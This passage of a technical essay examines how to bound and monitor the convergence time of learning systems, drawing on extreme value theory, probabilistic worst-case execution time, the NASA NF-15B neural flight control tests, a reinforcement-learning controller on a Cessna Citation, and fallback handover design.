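With ξ = −0.2, the tail ends at 15 seconds, so no run misses the deadline, but with ξ = 0.3, about one run in 2,000 does.

The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate. With k runs above the threshold u, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A test of 1,000 runs leaves 50 above u, so if the true value of ξ is 0, the 95% interval is about −0.28 to 0.28. Even with σ known exactly, the miss probability could be anything from zero to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 31,000 runs, and the miss probability could still be anywhere from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Showing a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ by counting misses would take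 1.5 million runs, so the method saves work, but the saving depends on the curve having the right form. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for false positives in estimates of ξ, though for harmful outputs of language models rather than run times.

The last column of the table gives return levels. The m-run return level is the time that one run in m exceeds on average. The chance that at least one of m runs exceeds it is about 63%, so it is not a safe upper limit for all m runs. To have only a 1% chance that any of 10,000 runs is late, the engineer needs to set the deadline at roughly the million-run return level. At ξ = 0, that is 20.8 seconds, compared with 16.2 seconds for the 10,000-run level.

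### The 2024 study of convergence times

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan were, to their knowledge, the first to apply extreme value theory to the convergence times of machine-learning algorithms. They began with linear support vector machines, which separate two groups of data with a flat boundary. They trained these models on census and bank-marketing data, using five amounts of data from each.

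The baseline was the Bayes-factor test, which accepts the slowest time seen so far as the worst case after enough successive runs have not exceeded it. This took between 94 and 261 runs. Fitting a tail to those same runs gave forecasts of the slowest time in 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs. These forecasts were closer than the baseline to the actual slowest time in 25 of the 30 comparisons.

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. In one of the bank cases, the slowest of the first 168 runs took 819 milliseconds. The forecast for the slowest of 10,000 runs was 1,354 milliseconds, and the slowest actually took 1,357. At 10,000 runs, all ten forecasts were within about 14% of the slowest time, while the baseline was 3% to 51% too low.

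But the baseline is easy to beat. It can never predict a time longer than those already observed. The test behind it supports only the claim that at least 95% of runs are no slower than the predicted time, so we shouldn't expect it to predict the slowest of 10,000 runs.

The second part of the study covered four other training algorithms, with randomly generated datasets and settings, and three neural controllers. One controller brought a ball to rest on a tilting beam, another balanced a pendulum, and the third steadied an oscillating cart known as TORA. Each simulation started from a random state and included random disturbances. For the controllers, the convergence time was how long the system took to enter a small region around its resting state and stay there.

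Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan counted a forecast as accurate if its 95% interval contained the slowest time observed. By that measure they report 57% accuracy for training and 75% for controllers, which correspond to 8 of 14 forecasts and 9 of 12. The intervals printed in the paper give lower figures:

| System | Runs | ξ | Slowest run inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16,568 | 0.9 | 1 of 5 |
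| Decision tree | 9,348 | 0.16 | 3 of 5 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 3,900 | 0.25 | 1 of 3 |
| Gaussian process | 506 | −0.72 | 1 of 1 |
| Ball and beam | 10,000 | 0.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10,000 | 0.0 | 4 of 4 |
| TORA | 10,000 | 0.0 | 2 of 4 |

That makes 6 of 14 for training (43%) and 8 of 12 for controllers (67%). For example, the paper counts all five decision-tree forecasts as accurate, but the interval for 2,000 runs ends at 54.7 seconds and the slowest run took 54.9.

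### What the accuracy figures mean

For a deadline, the direction of a forecast's error matters more than its size. In all 12 cases where the slowest run fell outside the printed interval, it exceeded the upper limit. In the comparison with the baseline, the paper counts 22 of the 30 forecasts as too low, but the correct number is 21, because one forecast for the largest bank dataset was too high by the paper's own times (3,931 milliseconds forecast, 3,515 actual). An engineer who used these forecasts as deadlines would have seen at least one late run in most cases.

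Even with a perfect model, about 19 of 30 forecasts would be too low, because the slowest of m runs exceeds the m-run return level 63% of the time. A return level is therefore the wrong number to use as a deadline, and the results don't show that the fitted curves were bad.

The 95% intervals have a similar problem. They include uncertainty about the return level but not the random variation in the slowest run. In the example with ξ = 0, the return level for 10,000 runs is exactly 16.2 seconds, but the slowest of 10,000 runs would fall between 14.9 and 19.9 seconds in 95% of tests.

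Logistic regression shows how misleading this can be. The forecast for 500 runs was 11.0 seconds, with an interval from 10.9 to 11.4, but the slowest run took 14.8. For 1,000 runs, the forecast was 11.4 seconds and the slowest run took 26.8. According to the fitted curve, however, roughly one run in 4,000 should take 14.8 seconds or more, so there was about a 12% chance of at least one such run among 500. Calculating the miss probability from the curve would have given an engineer some warning, whereas the interval gave none.

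Wide intervals also make a forecast more likely to count as accurate. The only successful forecast for logistic regression was the one for 10,000 runs, whose interval of 10.6 to 30.2 seconds is too wide to help anyone choose a deadline. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the method becomes more accurate over longer horizons, but the improvement may be mostly due to the wider intervals. The same 26.8-second run was the slowest at four of the five horizons, so those four results are far from independent.

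The way they chose thresholds may hide the heaviest tails. They started at the mean plus two standard deviations and lowered the threshold whenever the fit was invalid, including when ξ was 1 or more. If a tail is that heavy, this procedure keeps lowering the threshold until the tail looks lighter. The ξ of 0.9 for logistic regression is close to the cut-off. It is also unclear how many runs in this part of the study they held back from the fits, so some forecasts may have partly described data already used to fit the curve.

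The controllers had much lighter tails than most of the training algorithms, probably because their starting states and disturbances came from fixed, narrow ranges. The training runs mixed different datasets and settings, and a mixture can contain a rare group of slow runs that the sample misses. If one in 1,000 cases of aileron damage takes three times as long to relearn, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs include no such case, and the tail of the other runs would show no sign of it. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan accept that their estimates hold only for the conditions they sampled.

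### From steps to seconds

The controllers' settling times are in simulated seconds, so they would be the same on any computer, but the training times depend on the computer used. In an aircraft, the number of iterations a learner needs and the time each iteration takes can both vary.

Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, separated the two for a program that locates a self-driving vehicle. The program, part of the open-source driving system Autoware, aligns each laser scan with a map by repeatedly improving an estimate of the vehicle's position. It stops when the improvements become small enough or after 30 iterations. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds.

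Each scan requires at most 3,968,000 comparisons, because the program makes at most 31 passes over at most 2,000 points and compares each point with at most 64 nearby map cells. Takano constructed an input that requires exactly this many. On a laptop processor, a new Rust version of the program took up to 588 milliseconds to process this input, and the existing C++ version took up to 988. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the Rust version did exactly the same work in 9.9 seconds. Across eight test inputs, the Raspberry Pi took 12 to 18 times as long as the laptop processor.

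The number of iterations alone predicts running time poorly. Among the test inputs that ran for all 30 iterations, the Rust version's median time ranged from 8 to 593 milliseconds, because some inputs have far more map cells near each point. To turn an iteration limit into a deadline, engineers therefore also need to limit the work in each iteration and measure or bound how long that work takes on the actual hardware.

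Takano also replayed scans from a drive through Istanbul, using deliberately poor starting estimates. On the 501 scans that overlapped the map, the C++ version exceeded 100 milliseconds 284 times, while the Rust version never did. But 73% of these scans reached the 30-iteration limit, compared with 44% when using the starting estimates recorded during the drive. Many of the answers produced on time may therefore not have converged.

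Takano tried to extrapolate the tail of the measured times but rejected the result. Successive measurements had correlations as high as 0.74, compared with about 0.03 for independent ones. If a correlation of 0.74 shrinks by the same factor with each additional run separating two measurements, 1,000 measurements contain about as much information about the mean as 150 independent ones. The fitted curves looked plausible, but Takano published only the longest times observed.

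### Probabilistic worst-case execution time

Engineers of embedded systems have faced this problem for much longer. The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a given processor. It is hard to calculate on modern processors, because how long each instruction takes depends on what the caches and other parts of the processor did before. In 2000, Alan Burns and Stewart Edgar proposed estimating it by applying extreme value theory to measured times. The result is a probabilistic worst-case execution time, a curve that gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding each time limit.

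The independence assumption was a problem from the start. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023) quotes an early study of real programs, which found that computing times were not independent and that the calculated chances of meeting deadlines could be too optimistic.

Bozhko and colleagues show how large the error can be by adding a second program to an example from Robert Davis and Liliana Cucu-Grosjean. The first program cycles through four paths that take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds. It runs four times in a 200-millisecond window and has priority over the second program, which needs 110 milliseconds in the same window. Whichever path comes first, the four runs together take at least 92 milliseconds, so the second program always misses its deadline. The usual calculation treats each run as an independent draw from the four paths, so it includes cases with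 several short runs in a row, which never happen, and gives the second program about a 25% chance of finishing on time.

A learner's iterations can easily be dependent in the same way. Suppose an iteration takes 10 milliseconds, or 20 when another program is using the memory, which happens 10% of the time. If the iterations are independent, the chance that 100 of them take more than 1.3 seconds in total is less than one in ten million. But if the other program uses the memory either throughout a relearning episode or not at all, one episode in ten takes 2 seconds, even though the distribution of single iteration times is the same.

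Some researchers have argued that a suitable upper-bound curve makes it safe to treat runs as independent. Cucu-Grosjean argued this in 2013 but has since written that independence assumptions still make such curves hard to calculate. Bozhko and colleagues show that a curve can lie above the distribution of every single run and still give wrong answers when engineers add run times together. They propose a stricter definition of the curve and use the proof assistant Coq to prove that treating runs as independent is safe under that definition. Engineers would still have to show that their measured curve meets it.

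Choosing the threshold is a second weakness, because no rule gives the best value. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, avoid it by extending Markov's inequality. For any k greater than 0,

P(T ≥ D) ≤ E[Tᵏ]/Dᵏ,

and an engineer can use whichever k gives the lowest bound. For one heavy-tailed Autoware program, an existing method of this kind gave a time limit about twice the longest time observed, at a probability of only one in 1,000. Toba and colleagues obtain tighter limits by replacing Tᵏ with functions that level off for large T, so that a few extreme runs have less effect.

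The inequality is certain to hold if the true average is known, but engineers have only the average of their sample. Suppose runs normally take 10 seconds, but one in 10,000 takes 1,000 seconds. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no slow runs. If it includes none, the bound calculated from the sample with k = 10 is 10⁻¹⁰ for the chance of a run longer than 100 seconds, but the true chance is 10⁻⁴. Methods of this kind restrict k to guard against such underestimates, but restricting k cannot add the slow runs missing from the sample.

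Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) use the tail more cautiously in *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation*. Their system runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 and estimates people's posture from radar. It has five settings, each with its own deadline, and none missed its deadline in 10,000 frames. Zheng and colleagues then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the slowest 5% of times for each setting. Every ξ was slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.08, which suggests that the times have an upper limit. But for four of the five settings, the time predicted to be exceeded once in a million frames was longer than the deadline, by 0.1 to 1.1 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that their 5% safety margin did not guarantee that the system would meet its deadlines, and suggested about 8% for uses that need a guarantee.

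The fits applied to a processor running nothing else. For the setting with a 45-millisecond deadline, they predicted that one frame in a million would take longer than 45.3 milliseconds. When other programs put heavy load on the memory and cache, 2.1% of frames missed the deadline and the slowest took 46.8 milliseconds. Any claim about convergence time should therefore include the load on the processor among its operating conditions.

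### Neural networks and reasoning models

A frozen neural network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, but its running time still varies. When the network runs on a GPU, part of this variation comes from the CPU that starts each computation. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that keeping the whole loop on the GPU reduced the standard deviation of running time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image-recognition networks.

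Small samples tend to make such networks look more likely to meet deadlines than they are. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) fitted curves to measured times and used them to choose the slowest processor speed that should keep missed deadlines to 5% or less. Fits to small samples underestimated the tail, so the chosen speed was too low and misses rose well above 5%.

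Language models vary far more, because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the number of tokens isn't fixed in advance. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, in which the 99th percentile of response length for a prompt was on average almost 11 times the median. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) also reports heavy-tailed response lengths for a fixed prompt in Qwen and Llama models.

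The scheduling paper's explanation is that the probability p of a response ending after each token varies with the direction the response has taken, and the longest responses come from directions in which p is tiny. If p were constant, long responses would become exponentially rare. If instead the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the chance of a response longer than n tokens falls only as 1/n^α, which in extreme value theory means ξ is 1/α. With α = 2, a deadline ten times as long makes misses only 100 times rarer. Other learners may have the same sort of tail, such as a controller that relearns easily after most kinds of damage but very slowly after a few.

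Slow runs may also matter the most. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had a reasoning model decide whether to accept laboratory samples in a simulation. If the answer came too late, the system rejected the sample. In a test of 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers would have been worth about five times as much as on-time ones, because the model tended to reason longest on the decisions where reasoning helped most. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit the system delivered.

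In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but the share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. No curve fitted to the times at eight requests could have predicted this, because the extra load slowed nearly every answer, not just the slowest few.

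## Flight tests and monitoring during operation

Proofs, models and test runs come before a learning system enters service, and they rely on assumptions about the conditions it will meet. Flight tests can check some of those assumptions, and a monitor can check the learning while the aircraft flies.

Adaptive control failed fatally long before anyone flew a neural network. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 rocket plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was then diving into thicker air, where its adaptive controller had to lower its gain. A pitching oscillation kept the gain too high, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. It had made 64 earlier flights without being lost. By the rule of three, that record supports only the claim that the loss rate was below about 5% per flight.

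### Neural control on a modified F-15

In early 2006, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project began flying neural adaptive control on an F-15 with extra control surfaces in front of its wings. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it worked. A reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. As in the version that Tiwari analysed, a conventional controller corrected any difference from that response, and a small neural network for each axis added a further correction. Each network's output was a weighted sum of its inputs. The networks had 23 weights in all, which could change 80 times a second:

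change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125 seconds.

G is the learning gain. The term with L pulls each weight towards zero, which helps to stop it from growing too large. Changing the weights had the same effect as changing the gains of the conventional controller, and could also link two axes, for example by using a roll command to correct the pitch.

The networks ignored errors inside a "dead zone" so that they wouldn't keep adapting when the aircraft was healthy. Engineers set its size to 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The dead zone was in effect the convergence criterion, because learning stopped once the errors were inside it.

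*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the preflight checks for a later version of the system. A Lyapunov proof, which tracks an energy-like quantity, guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. Like other stability proofs, it gave no time limit, and Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't give the size of the bound either. The engineers therefore relied heavily on simulation. They tested the software against each written requirement and simulated a sudden false command from the network at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally flew only manoeuvres in which the loads would stay within 80% of the airframe's design limit if such a fault occurred.

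Most of these checks concern what happens if the network goes wrong, not how fast it learns. Larson and colleagues want the networks to adapt quickly enough to help the pilot, but they don't say how quickly that is. In a simulator test with a healthy aircraft, four of the yaw weights were still growing when the test ended. The system still passed because the weights stayed small and switching the network off barely disturbed the aircraft.

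### What the F-15 flights found

The main test simulated a failure of the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. The flight computer froze the stabilator at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. When the pilot then pulled the stick, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the project was supposed to show that adaptation could improve the handling of an aircraft with a failure by one level, for instance from "acceptable" to "satisfactory". The first set of flights tested adaptation at only one combination of speed and altitude.

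Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for fine tracking:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
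| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating without adaptation improved from 5 to 3 between the first and second attempts, which suggests that the pilot was learning too. This left the network less to improve. It may also have affected what the network learned, because the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. Pitch and roll then rose and fell together, and a learner has trouble separating two effects that always occur at the same time.

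The adaptation helped in some ways. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, pilot A said the aircraft felt much more like a healthy one, and the unwanted roll fell by about 30% near the frequency that mattered most. But in two of the three tests, pilot B experienced pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft oscillating.

In a typical flight, the weights changed when the failure occurred and again about 50 seconds into the recording, when the pilot began to fly more aggressively. Ten seconds later they were nearly constant, as they would be if learning had converged. But in the two flights with oscillations, the final weights gave the aircraft an abnormal roll response.

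To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. Most of the abnormal response came from a pitch weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. Moving one roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 would have cancelled the effect. But this weight hardly changed during the task, because all the roll errors were inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The roll network had met a convergence criterion that was wrong for a damaged aircraft. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it too sensitive.

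*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) reports a second problem. The networks took the conventional controller's error correction as an input, and the same error also drove the learning. Signals took 50 to 60 milliseconds to travel between the network and the flight computer, so every stick movement produced a brief error that no weight could remove. The weight on the error-correction input grew nonetheless, which acted like a higher gain and caused oscillations. The oscillations produced more error, which made the weight grow faster.

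The redesigned networks no longer used this input. They also had a modified learning rate, a weight-decay term, and one dead zone per axis instead of one per input. In flight tests with control-surface failures, the new system performed significantly better than both the earlier networks and the aircraft without adaptation. Burken and colleagues warn that giving a network more inputs to handle more kinds of damage usually makes its weights take longer to converge.

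### Learning to fly a business jet

Few adaptive controllers have flown on civil aircraft, and the FAA has certified none. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of one on a Cessna Citation II, which falls under the European rules for large aeroplanes. The controller started with no model of the aircraft. It estimated 1,000 times a second how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces, and used these estimates to learn how to follow commands for pitch rate or roll rate.

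None of the project's 15 specifications limited how long the controller could take to converge. The engineers tested 11 of them. The other four covered turbulence, the speed and overshoot of the response, engine failure and handling qualities, so the tests left out much of what a damaged aircraft would need.

In the first successful flight, learning followed a fixed timetable. For 20 seconds, the elevator made a set series of movements while the controller estimated its model. The controller then trained for 40 seconds before the engineers froze and tested it. Later versions kept learning throughout the flight but still began with 20 seconds of model learning, which is a long time for an aircraft that may have only a few seconds to recover.

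Shortening this phase was risky. The engineers judged afterwards that it had been too short in two of the August 2023 trials. In one, the aircraft's response oscillated, and in the other, the aircraft drifted away from level flight. In two earlier trials, the controller learned the wrong sign for the elevator's effect, and in at least one of them its commands were reversed as a result.

Konatala and colleagues list 36 trials and mark seven as failures. Of the 26 trials starting with the first success with continuous learning, 24 succeeded. If these 26 trials were independent and representative, they would support a failure rate below about 22% at 95% confidence.

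Both failures in those 26 trials occurred when the crew extended the flaps from 0 to 40 degrees in two steps and retracted them, all while the controller was learning. The controller worked when the flaps moved only to 15 degrees and back, and it worked with slight oscillation when a trial began with the flaps at 40 degrees. Two failures are too few to establish a cause, but damage in flight also changes an aircraft after its controller has adapted to it. A test that sets the new configuration in advance could therefore make relearning look easier than it is.

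### Monitoring the quality of learning

A monitor could warn the crew or the flight computer that the controller is still learning. Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Confidence Tool for this purpose. It assigns each weight in the network a probability distribution based on the data seen so far, and uses these distributions to calculate how uncertain the network's output is.

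Suppose a network adds up two weighted inputs, currently 2 and 1, and the errors in their weights are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The standard deviation of the output is then √((2 × 0.1)² + (1 × 0.3)²) = 0.36, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.7. If a sharp manoeuvre raises the second input to 4, the interval widens to about ±2.4, even though the weights are no less certain. A narrow interval in gentle flight therefore doesn't show that the network is ready for a sharp manoeuvre.

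Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested the tool in the F-15 simulator. The interval was narrow before a simulated canard failure and widened sharply after it. The interval then narrowed considerably as the pilot moved the stick and the network learned. Jacklin's *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006) also presents results for a 2-degree stabilator failure, in which high confidence coincided with small control errors.

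The tool doesn't require the correct weights, which makes it especially useful after unknown damage. But it measures how consistent the data are with the network's current weights, so it could report high confidence in a network that has settled on a poor solution. To use it to check convergence by a deadline, engineers would also have to choose how narrow the interval must be and show that a network that meets this limit controls the aircraft well.

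*Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) describes monitors that look for signs that learning is diverging. They use several Lyapunov-like functions, each of which detects a different kind of instability in learning, and combine the results into a single degree of belief. In experiments on data from an adaptive flight control system, the monitors detected divergence.

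How the monitors' beliefs are combined affects safety. Yerramalla and colleagues used Murphy's rule, which averages the beliefs and then combines the average with itself. Suppose two monitors assign a belief of 0.9 to "stable" and a third assigns 0, and each assigns the rest to "diverging". The average for "stable" is 0.6, and the rule gives 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. This prevents one faulty monitor from determining the result, but the combined result can also miss a problem that only one monitor detects. Engineers might prefer to let any single monitor trigger a handover and accept more false alarms.

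### Forecasting the learning time

These monitors assess the current state of learning, but predicting whether a learner will meet a deadline requires a forecast. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes a monitor that estimates how many more steps a reinforcement learner will need. It applies to a learner that has adopted a new policy and must learn the value of each action under it. Convergence proofs for Q-learning give either no time or an extremely long one, so even a rough forecast would be useful.

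The forecast first assumes that the learner updates its whole table of values at once, using the Q-learning rule with the average next Q in place of the largest:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × average next Q).

Here α is the step size. If the rewards are fixed, they cancel when one update is subtracted from the next. The difference is (1 − α) times the previous change plus at most αγ times the largest previous change. Each full update therefore multiplies the largest change by at most 1 − α(1 − γ).

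The paper's example is a fictional police department whose software assigns a patrol car to one of three areas for each of six hourly shifts a night. The reward for a shift ranges from 0 to 3, depending on the severity of the crime the patrol finds. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, each update multiplies the change in the values by at most 0.625. The values lie between 0 and 6, so the first change is at most 6, and reducing it to the threshold of 0.05 takes at most 10.19 updates.

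A real learner updates only the entry for the state it is in. The monitor therefore multiplies the number of updates by the longest average time between visits to the same state-action pair, excluding pairs the policy never reaches. The patrol schedule is fixed, so each shift recurs every six transitions. The forecast is 10.19 × 6 = 61.1, or 62 transitions after rounding up, which is just over ten nights. The formula as printed rounds the updates up to 11 first, which would give 66. In the simulation, the learner met the threshold after about 30 transitions, or five nights.

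One example of faster learning than forecast doesn't prove that the forecast is an upper limit, and Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho call it a rough estimate. One weakness is that it uses average revisit times. Suppose a learner needs ten visits to a state that it reaches at random, once in 100 transitions on average. The forecast is 1,000 transitions, but the learner has a 46% chance of having made fewer than ten visits by then. The order of visits also matters, because a full update improves every value together, while single updates may repeatedly use neighbouring values that are still wrong.

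The assumption of fixed rewards is doubtful even for the police patrol, since officers on the same shift won't find the same crime every night. With α = 0.75, a reward that is 1 higher than expected moves the estimate by 0.75, which is 15 times the threshold, so the values would never settle if rewards varied randomly like this.

The threshold also applies to the change per update, which can be much smaller than the remaining error. If α were 0.01 and the values started at 0 when they should be 6, the first update would change them by only 0.03. The learner would meet the threshold of 0.05 immediately, with almost all of the error remaining. To guarantee an error below 0.05 under full updates, the change has to fall below 0.05 × α(1 − γ). In the patrol example, this stricter criterion raises the forecast only from 62 to 74 transitions.

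The forecast fails when the environment changes, because the monitor calculates revisit times from the probabilities of each state following another, and those probabilities are no longer valid. It has to estimate them again before it can make a new forecast. A companion monitor can report when the learner has collected enough data for this, but can't predict when that will be.

Until then, engineers can only choose a cutoff frequency, ignore any state-action pair that occurs less often, and assume that all the others occur at least that often. With a cutoff of one in 100 transitions, the patrol forecast is 1,019 transitions, which would take 10 seconds for a controller that makes 100 decisions a second. With a cutoff of one in 1,000, the forecast is about 10,200 transitions, or 102 seconds. Damage to an aircraft changes the environment, so the monitor is least informative in the case that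 matters most here. It also works only with a finite table of states, which excludes most neural controllers.

### Handing over in time

If learning is going to be late, the latest moment to start handing over to a fallback controller is

D − detection time − switching time − recovery time.

Suppose an aircraft has to be under control within 4 seconds. The monitor needs 0.25 seconds to confirm a problem, switching takes 0.05 seconds, and the fallback needs 2 seconds to steady the aircraft. The learner then has 1.7 seconds before the monitor has to act.

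During development, engineers on the F-15 project found that their first monitor could act too late or not at all. It was meant to protect the aircraft from a "hardover", in which a faulty network suddenly commands a large movement of a control surface and holds it there. The monitor switched to the conventional control laws when the aircraft exceeded preset limits, such as one on acceleration. In a pitch hardover test, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a roll test, it never disconnected the network because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

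The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. Commands can change quickly inside a window, but the window moves slowly. If a command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it down and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. The limiter kept the acceleration in the pitch test to about 2.3 g.

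A limiter that acts this quickly can also interrupt useful learning. Larson and colleagues report that in a few simulations it disconnected the network almost as soon as it was engaged, typically with the most severe failures. They solved this in simulation by using recorded inputs from a human pilot, who could compensate for the failure. The limiter's settings also depended on the type and size of the failure, which the engineers knew because they had chosen the failure themselves. After real damage, the failure would first have to be identified, which would use up more of the available time.

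Late learning is harder to detect than a hardover because there is no sudden change, only an error that doesn't fall fast enough. Engineers could set intermediate checkpoints, such as requiring the error to halve within the first second, but they would need evidence that learners that miss a checkpoint usually miss the deadline too.

### Getting a good enough answer from several components

Some systems can consult other components before they give up. Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, consider a vehicle that must regularly confirm that its path is clear. It can run several components, some of them based on machine learning, and each returns an answer with an estimate of its uncertainty. Designers know how long each component takes, the worst uncertainty it can return, and the uncertainty it returns in all but very unusual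 conditions. The paper uses this example:

| Component | Running time | Worst-case uncertainty | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

The vehicle has to reduce the combined uncertainty to 10⁻⁹ within 8 units of time. Running all three components would take 9 units, but a fixed plan can run only components 2 and 3, which always takes 7 units and gives a combined uncertainty of at worst 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹.

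An adaptive plan runs component 3 first. If it returns an uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ or less, as it typically does, running component 1 next is enough to reach the target, and the answer arrives after 6 units. Otherwise, component 2 runs next and the answer arrives after 7. The plan meets the deadline in both cases and is usually faster than the fixed one. Baruah and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best plan of this kind before the vehicle sets off. The computation roughly doubles with each extra component, but a modest laptop could handle about 30.

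Multiplying the uncertainties assumes that the components make mistakes independently. If fog makes all three wrong at the same time once in 100,000 checks, the chance of a joint error is at least 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the target. The scheme guarantees that the calculated uncertainty will reach its target by the deadline, so its usefulness depends on how well that figure reflects the real risk.

If the vehicle doesn't reach the target in time, an emergency handler takes over and may bring it to a stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to be able to fly it.

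### Whether a fallback replaces the convergence guarantee

In the F-15's stabilator-failure tests, flying without adaptation was a good fallback. After some practice, pilots rated the aircraft 3 or 4 for fine tracking without it. With damage like this, the aircraft is less pleasant to fly if the network learns late, but it isn't in danger. Engineers therefore don't need a convergence guarantee to keep the aircraft safe, but they need evidence that a half-trained network can't do harm before the monitor disconnects it.

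Even a fairly reliable fallback can increase the risk if it has to take over early. Suppose the learner takes longer than 1.7 seconds in 5% of episodes but longer than 4 seconds in only 0.1%. Without a fallback, the aircraft is lost in 0.1% of episodes. A monitor that hands over every unfinished episode at 1.7 seconds sends 5% of episodes to the fallback, and most of these would have converged in time. If the fallback fails in more than 2% of the episodes it receives, the aircraft is less safe than without one. A good forecast would help, because the monitor could leave the learner in control when it is likely to finish soon.

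The convergence guarantee therefore becomes less demanding to the extent that the fallback can handle the same damage. But the main reason to install a learning controller is to survive damage that conventional control can't handle, and in those cases the learner still has to converge by the full deadline D with the original ε.

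## Why a system can converge on time and still be unsafe

A learner that always converges by its deadline can still cause an accident. It may settle on a harmful solution, or it may be working in conditions that its guarantee doesn't cover. The probability of an unsafe outcome therefore has an upper bound with three parts:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(late) + P(wrong) + P(outside).

P(late) is the miss probability, P(T > D). P(wrong) is the probability that the system converges on time to an unsafe solution. P(outside) is the probability that an episode falls outside the assumed operating conditions, where the other two figures no longer apply.

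Suppose these probabilities are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to 0.0601. Reducing P(late) from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the sum only to 0.06001. Showing the lower value at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs with no missed deadlines, compared with 30,000 for the original value. Halving P(outside) from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the sum to 0.0351.

The true risk may be well below the sum, because many episodes outside the assumed conditions will end safely. But even if only one in ten ends badly, the sum is 0.0151, and late convergence makes up less than 1% of it. The bound is also less certain than its parts. If engineers establish each of the three figures with 95% confidence, they can claim only 85% confidence that all three hold.

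### Wrong solutions

Nguyen's remark that incorrect learning is worse than none makes sense for flight control. A controller that learns too late may leave the aircraft with its old settings, which are often partly right, but one that learns the wrong thing can work against the pilot. The business-jet controller did this when it learned the wrong sign for the elevator's effect.

One way to get a wrong solution on time is to stop at a poor local optimum. Suppose a learner with a single weight w uses gradient descent to minimise the error

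(w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.31.

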